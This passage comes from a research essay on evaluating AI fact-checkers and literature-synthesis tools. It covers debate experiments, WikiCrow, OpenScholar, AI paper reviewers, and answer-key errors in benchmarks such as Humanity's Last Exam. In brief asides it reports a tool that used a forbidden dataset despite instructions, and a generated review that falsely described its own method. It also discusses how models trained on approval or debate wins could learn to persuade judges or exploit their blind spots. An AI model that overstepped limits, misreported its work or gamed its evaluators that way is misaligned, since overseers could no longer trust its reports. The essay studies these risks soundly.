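How the general practitioners changed their minds is also a concern. They first judged each section alone, and in 12% of these judgements they said they needed to do research. After reading comments from the annotators and GPT-5, they decided that almost all of these sections contained an error. The fact-checkers, who had to look for evidence themselves, initially needed research in 35% of their judgements. In nearly a quarter of those cases, the evidence they found indicated no error.

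The two groups had different knowledge and instructions, so this contrast proves little by itself. But it suggests that some doctors may have relied on a comment when they didn't know enough to judge for themselves. Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could mislead reviewers, but their data have no known answers, so they can't be used to measure how often this happened. DeepFact includes claims with known answers, but too few of those claims are sound to show how often specialists accept false criticism.

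### Evidence, explanations and verdicts

Showing people a model's evidence has different effects from showing them its conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 80 crowdworkers that compared passages from a search engine with a language model's explanations of whether a claim was true. People relied too much on incorrect explanations, and Si and colleagues concluded that explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages.

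Jain and colleagues tested the parts of a model's output in more detail by showing different combinations of them to separate groups of raters. Their assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The main comparison used the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident, where its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

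Raters who saw the assistant's search results and quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unassisted raters. When the hidden verdict was correct, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no measurable harm. Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% on the sentences the assistant had judged correctly. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the assistant had misjudged, and not significantly better over all 280 sentences.

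Whether a model's help is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the model is right and how people respond when it's wrong. Suppose that the model is right about a share $c$ of claims. If its help raises people's accuracy by $g$ on those claims and lowers it by $h$ on the others, people benefit overall when

$$c\,g>(1-c)\,h$$

In DeepFact's first audit round, the specialists gained 32 correct labels on the 104 claims that the agent judged correctly, so $g$ was 31 percentage points. They lost 4 on the 39 claims that it misjudged, so $h$ was 10 points. If these rates had stayed the same, the specialists would have benefited from any agent that was right about more than a quarter of the claims.

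The specialists may have resisted bad advice so well because they knew their fields and had written down a verdict before seeing the agent's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide first reduced their reliance on an AI system's advice. The planted errors probably helped too, because when only the specialist was right, they had usually spotted an error that the agent had missed. A specialist who has already found that the source gives one gene per 1,000 cells is hard to persuade that one per 300 is correct.

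Help that suits beginners can make people with more practice less accurate. In the last wave of Jain and colleagues' study, quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and people who saw the assistant's full output, with verdicts and confidence, were less accurate than those working alone. To know whether assistance still works, organisers therefore need to keep testing some annotators without it.

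Jain and colleagues got their best overall result by keeping the assistant's verdict when its confidence was high. For the other 280 sentences, they used the majority verdict of raters who had seen the quotations. This combination labeled 91.3% of all sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. The approach only works if the assistant's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and it leaves the assistant's confident mistakes unreviewed.

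### Criticism is easier to check than a defence

A model can also help by criticising a claim instead of explaining why it is true. The background section of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also invented some problems. According to Jain and colleagues, one such critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

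Elasky and colleagues tested when criticism helps a weaker judge, using models in every role. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, then argued for its answer. In some tests, a second copy of that model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why. The weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

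Critiques helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. If the critic said that a certain input would break a program, for example, the judge could work through that input. In the two pairings without an improvement, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one critique gave most of the benefit with less work. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and human judges may behave differently.

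Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers that they would otherwise have accepted. Similarly, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that it was considerably harder for models to learn to convince a judge of a correct solution than to learn to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots.

The manure sentence shows why this might be so. A critic can refute the figure of 3.2 by quoting one cell of a table, and a hydrologist can confirm the quotation in a minute. A model defending the claim that manure is the main route to the wells would need evidence about every other important route. It could leave one out, and the hydrologist might not notice.

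### Two models arguing before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that a judge who couldn't have answered the question can still recognise the better case. Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

Debate has worked best when the models could read something that the judge couldn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments in which debate helped judges answer questions about a text they couldn't see. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judges answer without it. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the debaters bringing evidence to the judge,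 much as an agent does for an auditor.

A single adviser can bring evidence too, but can also hide it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate with that adviser than with a debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opposing debater would have a reason to point out.

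Carro and colleagues studied people with false beliefs about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life). They recruited 507 participants for five experiments, and about half began with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate. The share of participants who chose the correct statement out of two rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

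The increase after debate was statistically significant, but guessing would have been right half the time. Judging by the percentages, about 92 people saw a debate and 80 had a single adviser. With groups that small, the final accuracy of 57.6% after debate isn't clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point gap between the two groups at the end could also be due to chance. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for the more confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy.

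*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, found that debate had a clearer advantage over a single adviser. People who saw debates were right 70.1% of the time, but those who already held mainstream views about the disease benefited most. Debate may therefore be least helpful to judges whose beliefs most need correcting.

Other tests have found no benefit. Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing explanations from their assistant, each with its own evidence and verdict. Accuracy didn't change significantly, whether the assistant's original verdict was right or wrong. Raters avoided the harm that one confident explanation had caused, but possibly because they ignored both explanations.

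Style can also influence a verdict when the evidence stays the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates, some of which gave one side extra jargon, longer speeches or other persuasive devices. These devices moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only manipulations that changed at least one model's verdict, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. But a model trained to win debates might well learn to use the same devices.

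Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval raised the share of programs that human judges misjudged from 31.3% to 45.7%. The agents in DeepFact were not trained to persuade the specialists who audited them. If developers rewarded a verifier for every challenge that a specialist accepted, it could learn to write convincing challenges instead of correct ones. The 90.9% would then be a poor guide to how well auditing works.

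### Auditing the claim about the wells

Suppose an agent disputes a hydrologist's label for the claim that manure is the main route to the wells. The hydrologist should already have recorded the label and the reasons for it. The hydrologist should next see the agent's quotations, with links to the exact tables or passages but no verdict, and open the source that matters most. The agent's verdict and reasoning should appear only after that.

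The hydrologist can record a label after each step. If the label changes after the quotations, the hydrologist can point to the passage that changed it. If it changes only after the agent's reasoning, a second specialist should check whether the hydrologist learned something new from the argument or was just persuaded by it. If the agent relies on, for example, a model of groundwater flow that the hydrologist can't evaluate, the explanation shouldn't change the label, however clear it seems, and the hydrologist should record what expertise is missing.

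The organisers also need to test the auditing. They can return a random sample of claims on which the hydrologist and the agent agreed, because shared mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed. They can also hide false challenges among the real ones, each with a genuine but irrelevant quotation and a plausible argument against a label known to be correct. The share of these that the hydrologist accepts would show how easily a misleading argument can overturn a correct label.

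## Comparing model-written syntheses with human-written ones

Researchers compare model-written syntheses with human-written ones to find out whether a person would have done better than the model. Auditing the model's report alone can't establish this, even if sources support 83% of its statements. The result of the comparison depends heavily on who wrote the human text, called the comparison text, and how long they had.

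### Designing the comparison

Suppose evaluators want to compare a model's report on resistance genes in wells with a published review. Both texts should answer the same question for the same readers, with access to the same literature up to the same date. Otherwise, the model's report may be rated higher only because it could draw on newer papers, or lower because the human authors had library subscriptions.

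The model must also not have access to the comparison text. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues asked several tools to find the articles behind a published review. They did not score the search by NotebookLM, Google's assistant for working with documents, because it used the review's public dataset despite being told not to. Leaks can also inflate human scores. In *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues report that several people in one round of testing scored above 90% on questions where earlier participants had averaged 66%. Copies of the questions had spread from GitHub to pages that Google indexed, and the researchers discarded the affected answers.

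Judges shouldn't know which text a model wrote. Headings, citation style and length can reveal this even when the author's name is hidden. Skarlinski and colleagues removed the formatting from the model-written and human-written statements, replaced every reference with a random number in brackets, and shuffled the statements together. Evaluators can test their blinding by asking judges at the end to guess which texts came from a model.

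Evaluators usually draw a random sample of statements from each text, with the same mix of topics in both samples. The statements should be about equally long, because longer ones are more likely to contain an error. Judges then compare each statement with its sources and separately say which text they prefer, because a single overall rating wouldn't show whether a judge had noticed an error or just disliked the prose.

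Evaluators should control for length separately. A text twice as long can have a lower error rate and still contain more errors, so evaluators should report errors both per statement and per text. Judges may also prefer a longer text because it covers more, or because it looks more thorough. Repeating the test with the model's text cut to the length of the human one helps separate these effects.

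### WikiCrow against Wikipedia

Skarlinski and colleagues, mainly at the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, built a system called PaperQA2. It searches for papers, has a language model summarise and score the most promising passages, follows citations to and from the best papers, and then writes an answer. Their second system, WikiCrow, uses PaperQA2 to answer questions about a gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance, and combines the answers into a Wikipedia-style article. The experiments date from 2024 and relied mostly on GPT-4 Turbo.

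The researchers compared WikiCrow's articles on 240 human genes with Wikipedia's articles on the same genes. Four expert researchers graded 375 statements without knowing where each came from. They judged whether the statement had a citation and whether the cited source supported it, and a single unsupported sentence made the whole statement fail. After they had set aside statements that they could not grade, such as those with inaccessible sources, 340 remained:

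| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Statements counted | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Supported, among cited statements | 86.1% | 71.2% |

The 21.5-point gap is too large to be due to chance. If the statements are independent, its 95% interval runs from about 12 to 31 points. But part of the gap comes from missing citations, and the sampling may have exaggerated that part. The researchers ended each WikiCrow statement at a citation or a paragraph break, so few of its statements could lack a citation. WikiCrow still leads by 15 points in the last row, which resembles citation precision and avoids this problem.

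None of these figures measures how many statements were true, because graders had to fail any specific statement that its source did not state, even a true one. Skarlinski and colleagues later sorted the unsupported statements by cause. They attributed 12 of WikiCrow's statements (7% of those counted) and 26 of Wikipedia's (15%) to faulty reasoning, such as contradicting a source or stretching its findings. This is probably the closest the study comes to comparing factual errors, but WikiCrow's own developers did the sorting.

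WikiCrow's rate of unsupported cited statements was 46% lower than Wikipedia's, but its articles were longer, averaging 1,219 words compared with 890. If statements were equally long in both, a WikiCrow article would still contain about 26% fewer unsupported cited statements than a Wikipedia article.

### Whether Wikipedia is a fair human standard

Wikipedia is a sensible standard for someone deciding which article to read. The comparison favored Wikipedia in one respect, because the researchers excluded its very short, incomplete articles. Wikipedia had longer articles on only 3,639 of the 19,255 human protein-coding genes. For the other genes, a reader's alternative to WikiCrow would be a stub or no article at all.

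Wikipedia is a much weaker measure of what human experts can do. Volunteers write its articles, often in pieces over many years. The gene articles averaged 890 words with a standard deviation of 715, so some must have received far more attention than others. The grading also suited a system designed to cite a paper for nearly everything it writes. A Wikipedia statement that linked to a database containing the right information still failed if the grader had to query the database and piece the answer together.

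The study therefore shows that WikiCrow's statements had better support than Wikipedia's, but not that WikiCrow writes better articles than a geneticist could. To test that, the researchers could pay specialists to cover the same four topics, with full access to the literature and a generous deadline, and have the same graders check both sets of articles. They would also need to count important omissions, such as the gene's main function.

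### PaperQA2 against human searchers

Skarlinski and colleagues compared PaperQA2 with trained scientists on a narrower task. LitQA2 has 248 multiple-choice questions about recent biology papers, each written so that the answer appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Nine people who had or were pursuing a relevant PhD answered batches of questions. They had about a week and could use their institutions' journal subscriptions and any online tool except AI, though nobody could enforce the ban on AI.

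Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision is the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

| | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| PaperQA2 | 66.0% | 85.2% |
| Human searchers | 67.7% | 73.8% |

Out of 100 questions, PaperQA2 would get about 66 right and 12 wrong, and decline the rest. The people would get about 68 right and 24 wrong, twice as many mistakes. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses at least a fifth of a point, PaperQA2 scores higher.

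However, the payments gave people a reason to guess rather than leave a question blank, because they earned a bonus for each correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one. A penalty for mistakes would probably have raised their precision. PaperQA2's measured precision may be somewhat too high, because the team used LitQA2 while designing the system. With GPT-4 Turbo, its precision was 91% on the 147 older questions but 82% on 101 questions added after most of the design work. Its accuracy was about 64% on both sets.

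### What experts preferred in OpenScholar

OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), answers research questions using passages from 45 million open-access papers. Asai, He and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *OpenScholar*, and published the final version in *Nature* in February 2026. For comparison, they commissioned answers from PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, who wrote about their own fields and spent an average of 56 minutes on each question. These answers are a better test of expert writing than Wikipedia articles, though an hour is very little time for a literature review.

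Sixteen scientists then compared the answers in pairs. According to the University of Washington, they preferred OpenScholar's answers to the human-written ones 51% of the time when it ran on its own small model and 70% when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o without OpenScholar's search 32% of the time. In the preprint, which gives almost identical percentages, the small model won 51% of its comparisons, tied 12% and lost 37%, a lead of 14 percentage points over the human writers.

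Expert preference can be a poor guide to accuracy. When GPT-4o answered without searching, it fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations, yet experts preferred its answers to human ones about a third of the time. In the preprint, they rated 70% of those answers useful. OpenScholar cited sources about as accurately as the human experts did, and the researchers found no invented references in its computer science or biomedical answers.

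The judges spent about five minutes on each comparison, which gave them little chance to notice such problems. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) gives average lengths of 424 words for the human answers, and 706 and 1,447 words for those of the two OpenScholar systems. At 240 words a minute, just reading a human answer and one from the system with shorter answers takes nearly five minutes, or nearly eight with the longer answers. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have paid more attention to overall writing quality than to factual correctness or citation accuracy.

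The ratings also seem to depend on what the judges saw alongside each answer. The preprint's figures imply that judges rated 84% of the human answers useful when comparing them with GPT-4o's, but only 58% when comparing them with those of OpenScholar on GPT-4o. Differences between judges could explain some of this gap, since one to three people assessed each pair, but much of it probably reflects the contrast with a fuller answer. If so, the judges were roughly rating how useful each answer was compared with the other, and evaluators who want an absolute rating should show each answer by itself.

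### Whether length explains the preference

Coverage was the main advantage of both OpenScholar systems. In 59 written explanations of their preferences, judges mentioned coverage most often (29%) and citations least often (9%). Longer answers can cover more, so judges might have preferred length itself. In the preprint, OpenScholar's answers were 2.0 times as long as the human ones when it used the small model and 2.4 times as long when it used GPT-4o. The lengths that *Times Higher Education* took from the *Nature* article imply ratios of 1.7 and 3.4.

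To test this explanation, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten OpenScholar's answers to 50 questions. The shortened answers averaged 333 words, and judges preferred them or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. Length alone therefore can't explain the result for the GPT-4o system.

The test used only 50 questions, so the 75% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. That figure also combines wins with ties, so some wins could have become ties without changing it. The researchers did not test shortened answers from the small model, whose narrower lead would be easier to lose. Judges also gave the shortened answers 4.6 out of 5 for coverage and the full ones 4.4, even though the full ones contained far more material. The 50 questions may have been easier, or judges may have taken a tightly written answer to be a complete one.

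A summary also keeps the benefits of the longer draft. GPT-4o could choose the best points from a wide search, while a human writer had an hour to both search and write. This is a real advantage of the system rather than a flaw in the test, but it means the experiment controlled for text length and not for the amount of research behind the text.

### Scoring answers against a rubric

Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench, a benchmark of about 3,000 research questions, for OpenScholar. The benchmark's computer science part, ScholarQA-CS, has 100 questions, and a model grades the answers against lists of points written by experts. According to a Japanese press release, Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス* (2026), OpenScholar beat GPT-4o by 6.1% and PaperQA2 by 5.5% in correctness. The comparison may be unfair to PaperQA2, since the preprint explains that Asai and colleagues ran it without the paywalled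 papers its developers could use.

"Correctness" is also a misleading name for the score on ScholarQA-CS. The points that the experts listed determine 60% of it, and the other 40% depends on length, expertise, citations and quoted excerpts. The experts often asked for background and elaboration that the question didn't strictly require, and Asai and colleagues found that language models are good at supplying these. The experts had seen answers from four AI systems before they finalised their lists. A correct but brief answer could therefore score lower than a fuller one with a mistake.

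According to a *Nature* report quoted by Human Progress, Asai tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on ScholarQA-CS with web access. GPT-5 scored 55%, human experts 54% and a version of OpenScholar 57%. GPT-5's one-point lead over the experts on about 100 questions is too small to mean much. Experts could also lose points for leaving out background, so their score doesn't mean they were wrong nearly half the time.

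Without web access, GPT-5 fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations, about half GPT-4o's rate. The number of references requested also matters. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, which tested cardiology topics, no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh entry.

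### Criticising papers

Reviewing a manuscript requires more judgement than summarising published findings. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro with the official human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They split the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists from matching fields then judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. This took them 469 hours, or nearly ten minutes per criticism, whereas OpenScholar's judges spent five minutes on two whole answers.

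On a measure that combined all three judgements, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The other two models did about as well as the best human. The comparison favours the humans, because it uses the best of up to three people, chosen after the ratings were in. That makes GPT-5.2's lead more impressive. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but they had an advantage because their correct criticisms were more often significant and well evidenced.

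The format of the reviews probably helped the models. The researchers told the models to make at most five criticisms per paper, and the models averaged 4.2. Human reviews averaged 8.8, and a reviewer who lists every concern will include more minor ones. The models also had to attach quotations and comments to each point, while human reviewers often wrote a sentence or two for an editor who knew the field. A fairer test would ask people for their five most important criticisms, with evidence in the same format.

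About 26% of the models' criticisms concerned issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. But two models reviewing the same paper overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two people. A second model therefore adds less than a second person. The scientists also found that the models had 16 recurring weaknesses that human reviewers didn't share, including a poor grasp of the methods accepted in a particular subfield.

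Skarlinski and colleagues had earlier tested a related skill with ContraCrow, a version of PaperQA2 that looks for published findings that contradict a paper's claims. Experts who saw its reasoning and evidence agreed with 70 of 100 contradictions it reported. In a second test, experts judged other claims after seeing the passages ContraCrow had read but not its reasoning. They agreed with ContraCrow on 60% of these claims and with each other on 76%. The second set included claims that ContraCrow had not flagged, so the drop from 70% to 60% doesn't measure how much its reasoning influenced the experts. The gap between 60% and 76% suggests that ContraCrow judged contradictions differently from the experts, and the researchers suspect it was overconfident.

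### Reviews that follow a formal method

The review of cross-education that Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research tool generated in April 2025 had problems beyond its citations. Morrone and colleagues had asked for a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic using a documented method. The article stated that it followed the standard reporting guidelines, but it omitted the number of studies found and, in place of the required flow diagram, had a note that one "could be inserted here". It also described people screening reference lists by hand, which had not happened.

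The four specialists did find some strengths, including a good summary of the debate over how to measure changes in the brain. Their overall verdict is hard to compare with the OpenScholar results, because they knew a model had written the article and they had no human-written review to judge alongside it. Blinding might have softened their comments on style, but the article's account of the method would still have been false, and a reader who trusted the article could easily have believed it.

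Dedicated systems do much better when the method consists of well-defined steps. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested otto-SR, which used GPT-4.1 to select studies and o3-mini to extract their data. It included 96.7% of eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers, and both excluded about 98% of ineligible ones. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for humans. In two days, the researchers also used it to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews, and found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original authors had probably missed.

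Those missed studies show that even a careful published review is an imperfect standard. If the evaluators had treated the original lists as complete, they would have counted otto-SR's additional studies as mistakes. But selecting studies and copying out their results are the parts of a review with the clearest right answers, so doing them well doesn't establish that a model can explain why the studies disagree.

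### A test against a 102-article review

Al Kalbani and colleagues tested the whole process in 2026, from finding articles to proposing new research. Their standard was a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The review identified 102 articles that used the term and classified 18 as discussing it in substance and 84 as mentioning it in passing.

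Five tools searched for these articles in July and August. The best, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42, and all five together found 57. The researchers then gave two of the tools a university library login. Codex's total rose from 42 to 82, and that of Claude Code, with Claude Opus 5, rose from 15 to 79. Without the login, the comparison would have reflected the tools' access to subscription content more than their ability to search.

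Next, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, which ran on Gemini 3.5, received all 102 articles. They recognised the 18 substantial ones but also classified 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. A review based on those judgements would make the topic look far better studied than it is.

Each tool then wrote a synthesis on ten set themes. Two experts rated the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written which. Reviewer A was the lead author of the published review, and Reviewer B was a storm researcher who had not worked on it:

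| Tool | Veracity (A, B) | Insight (A, B) | Average of five criteria (A, B) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NotebookLM | 4.2, 3.7 | 3.4, 2.3 | 3.7, 2.8 |
| Codex | 3.7, 3.8 | 3.2, 2.4 | 3.3, 2.9 |
| Claude Code | 4.3, 3.6 | 4.2, 2.5 | 4.3, 2.8 |

Both experts rated every synthesis higher for veracity than for insight, but they disagreed about much else. Reviewer A clearly preferred Claude Code's synthesis, which was about twice as long as the others, while Reviewer B saw almost no difference among the three. Two judges are too few to establish which tool wrote the best synthesis.

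The experts also caught errors that checking citations would miss. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the 102 articles do, but the paper that first explained the mechanism describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. Another claimed "absolute consensus" on a point, although the prompt had told the tools not to claim consensus without evidence.

Al Kalbani and colleagues think their prompt caused some of the lack of insight. It penalised unsupported statements in several ways but never rewarded a well-argued interpretation, which favoured cautious writing. The prompt also helped the tools, because four of the ten themes came from problems that the published review had identified, so the tools had to discuss those problems without needing to find them first.

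The published review supplied the list of articles and their classifications, but the experts did not rate its text alongside the models' syntheses. We therefore don't know whether Reviewer B would have scored it above 2.5 for insight. A direct comparison would mix anonymised passages from the review with the models' passages on the same themes. Reviewer A would recognise the review's passages, so the judges would have to be experts who had neither written nor read the review.

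## Finding errors in human answer keys

People make mistakes when they write an answer key, the set of answers that a benchmark counts as correct. These mistakes hardly mattered while models made far more errors than the key contained. Once a model is more accurate than the key, most of its apparent errors may be errors in the key.

### How label errors limit a score

Suppose that people label claims as true or false and are right with probability $h$, while a model is right with probability $m$. If their mistakes are independent, both are right with probability $hm$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-h)(1-m)$. With only two possible labels, two wrong labels always match, so the model agrees with the key with probability

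$$A=hm+(1-h)(1-m)$$

If the people are right 90% of the time and the model 98%, then 1,000 claims divide up like this:

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model right | 882 | 98 |
| Model wrong | 18 | 2 |

The model agrees with the key on 884 claims and scores 88.4%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and a perfect model scores 90%, so the annotators' accuracy limits the score. Label errors also shrink the differences between models, because each extra point of accuracy adds only $2h-1=0.8$ points to the score, where $h$ is the annotators' accuracy. An eight-point lead in accuracy becomes a 6.4-point lead in score.

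The 98%-accurate model's answers differ from the key on 116 claims and are correct on 98 of them, or 84%. The 90%-accurate model's answers differ on 180 claims and are correct on half of them. A difference is therefore good evidence of an error in the key only if the model is clearly more accurate than the annotators.

An evaluator who knows $h$ can work backwards from the score:

$$m=\frac{A-(1-h)}{2h-1}$$

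A score of 88.4% implies that the model's accuracy $m$ is 98% if the annotators' accuracy $h$ is 0.90, but only 95.7% if $h$ is 0.92. The correction therefore depends on an accurate estimate of $h$, which few benchmarks measure well. For questions with short written answers, two wrong answers rarely match, so agreement is close to $hm$ and the highest possible agreement is still $h$.

### Models that repeat human mistakes

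A model's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of people's. Both may have learned the same misconception, or an annotator and a verifier may both accept the manure sentence's figure of 3.2 because they read the same inaccurate press release. If $x$ is the share of claims that both get wrong, the disagreements consist of the key's other errors, $(1-h)-x$, and the model's other errors, $(1-m)-x$. Subtracting these from 1 gives

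$$A=h+m-1+2x$$

Suppose a model is right on 900 of the 1,000 claims, and 50 of its 100 mistakes are also in the key. It scores 90%, while the model with 98% accuracy scores 88.4% if its mistakes are independent of the key's. The less accurate model scores higher whenever it shares more than 42 mistakes with the key, and it scores 100% if it shares all 100.

Training on human labels could make this worse, because a model can raise its reward by learning the annotators' mistakes as well as their knowledge.

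### How wrong answers entered Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows how a benchmark can collect wrong answers when its questions are selected for difficulty. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, describes the selection process. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, and each question was tested on several leading models before a person reviewed it. A short-answer question went to review only if all the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did.

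This filter favours questions with wrong keys. If the contributor's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question passes. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit questions, of which about 13,000 passed. If 3% of the attempts had wrong answers and all of those passed, they would make up 16% of the questions sent to reviewers.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they didn't have to check a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. The review instructions appear in Phan, Gatti and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), an earlier version of the same article. After releasing the questions, Scale AI offered rewards for reports of major errors.

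In 2025, FutureHouse, the laboratory that developed PaperQA2, used human reviewers and AI tools to compare the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published literature. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

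The organisers replied with lower figures. They had recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and then repeated the audit on another 200. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the final answers, with a margin of error of about five points for a sample of that size. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found about 18% disagreement, which rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

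The organisers argue that one reviewer can easily miss something important. In some cases, another reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Some questions also drew on contributors' own experiments, so a literature search might not settle them. These are good reasons to use several reviewers, but the organisers' procedure could still miss errors, because a flagged question stayed under discussion until the auditors, organisers and original author agreed. This gave the author a chance to talk the others out of a valid objection. An answer that rests on unpublished experience may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether a model that disagrees with it is wrong.

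The true error rate in these subjects was probably between 18% and 29%. Even at 18%, a perfect model would score only about 82%.

### HLE-Verified

Zhai and colleagues later rechecked all 2,500 questions for HLE-Verified. Outside experts judged each problem, answer and explanation, while several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then kept a question unchanged only if they had positive evidence that both its problem and its answer were sound. Two teams independently proposed corrections to the faulty questions that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them.

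Of the 2,500 questions, 668 were kept unchanged, 1,143 were revised and 689 were left as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the total, but the share of wrong original answers is smaller. Many of the revised questions had a sound answer and a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

Some corrections were simple. One medical question described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, and its key placed the damage in the reticular formation instead of the midbrain. Others depended on how the question was interpreted. A computing question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the second model would accept a word if the two models were identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics processors can introduce tiny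 numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which follows from the algorithm. It might have been better to also reword the question to specify the algorithm rather than real hardware.

The revisions had a large effect on scores. The "corrected questions" below are those whose problem or answer Zhai and colleagues changed, and all the results exclude questions with images:

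| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues report gains of 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the corrected questions, though DeepSeek's overall gain was slightly larger. The overall ranking didn't change, but GPT-5.2 rose from third to first on the corrected questions. Its calibration error on those questions (the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28, so much of its apparent overconfidence had come from faulty questions.

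The two gains can be used to estimate roughly how many questions were faulty. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the corrected questions and 10 points overall, so the corrected questions must have made up about 26% of the test. The other models' gains give similar estimates. These are well above the organisers' figure of 15.4%, but they include repairs to notation that may not have changed the right answer.

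The weaker models scored nearly as well as the stronger ones on the corrected questions. Grok scored 43% on them and, by the same arithmetic, about 24% on the rest, while Gemini scored 49% and 48%. Many of the corrected questions may have been fairly easy and entered the exam only because their keys were wrong. But the corrections may also favour answers that models tend to give, because the instructions for the model that proposed repairs included earlier models' answers. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

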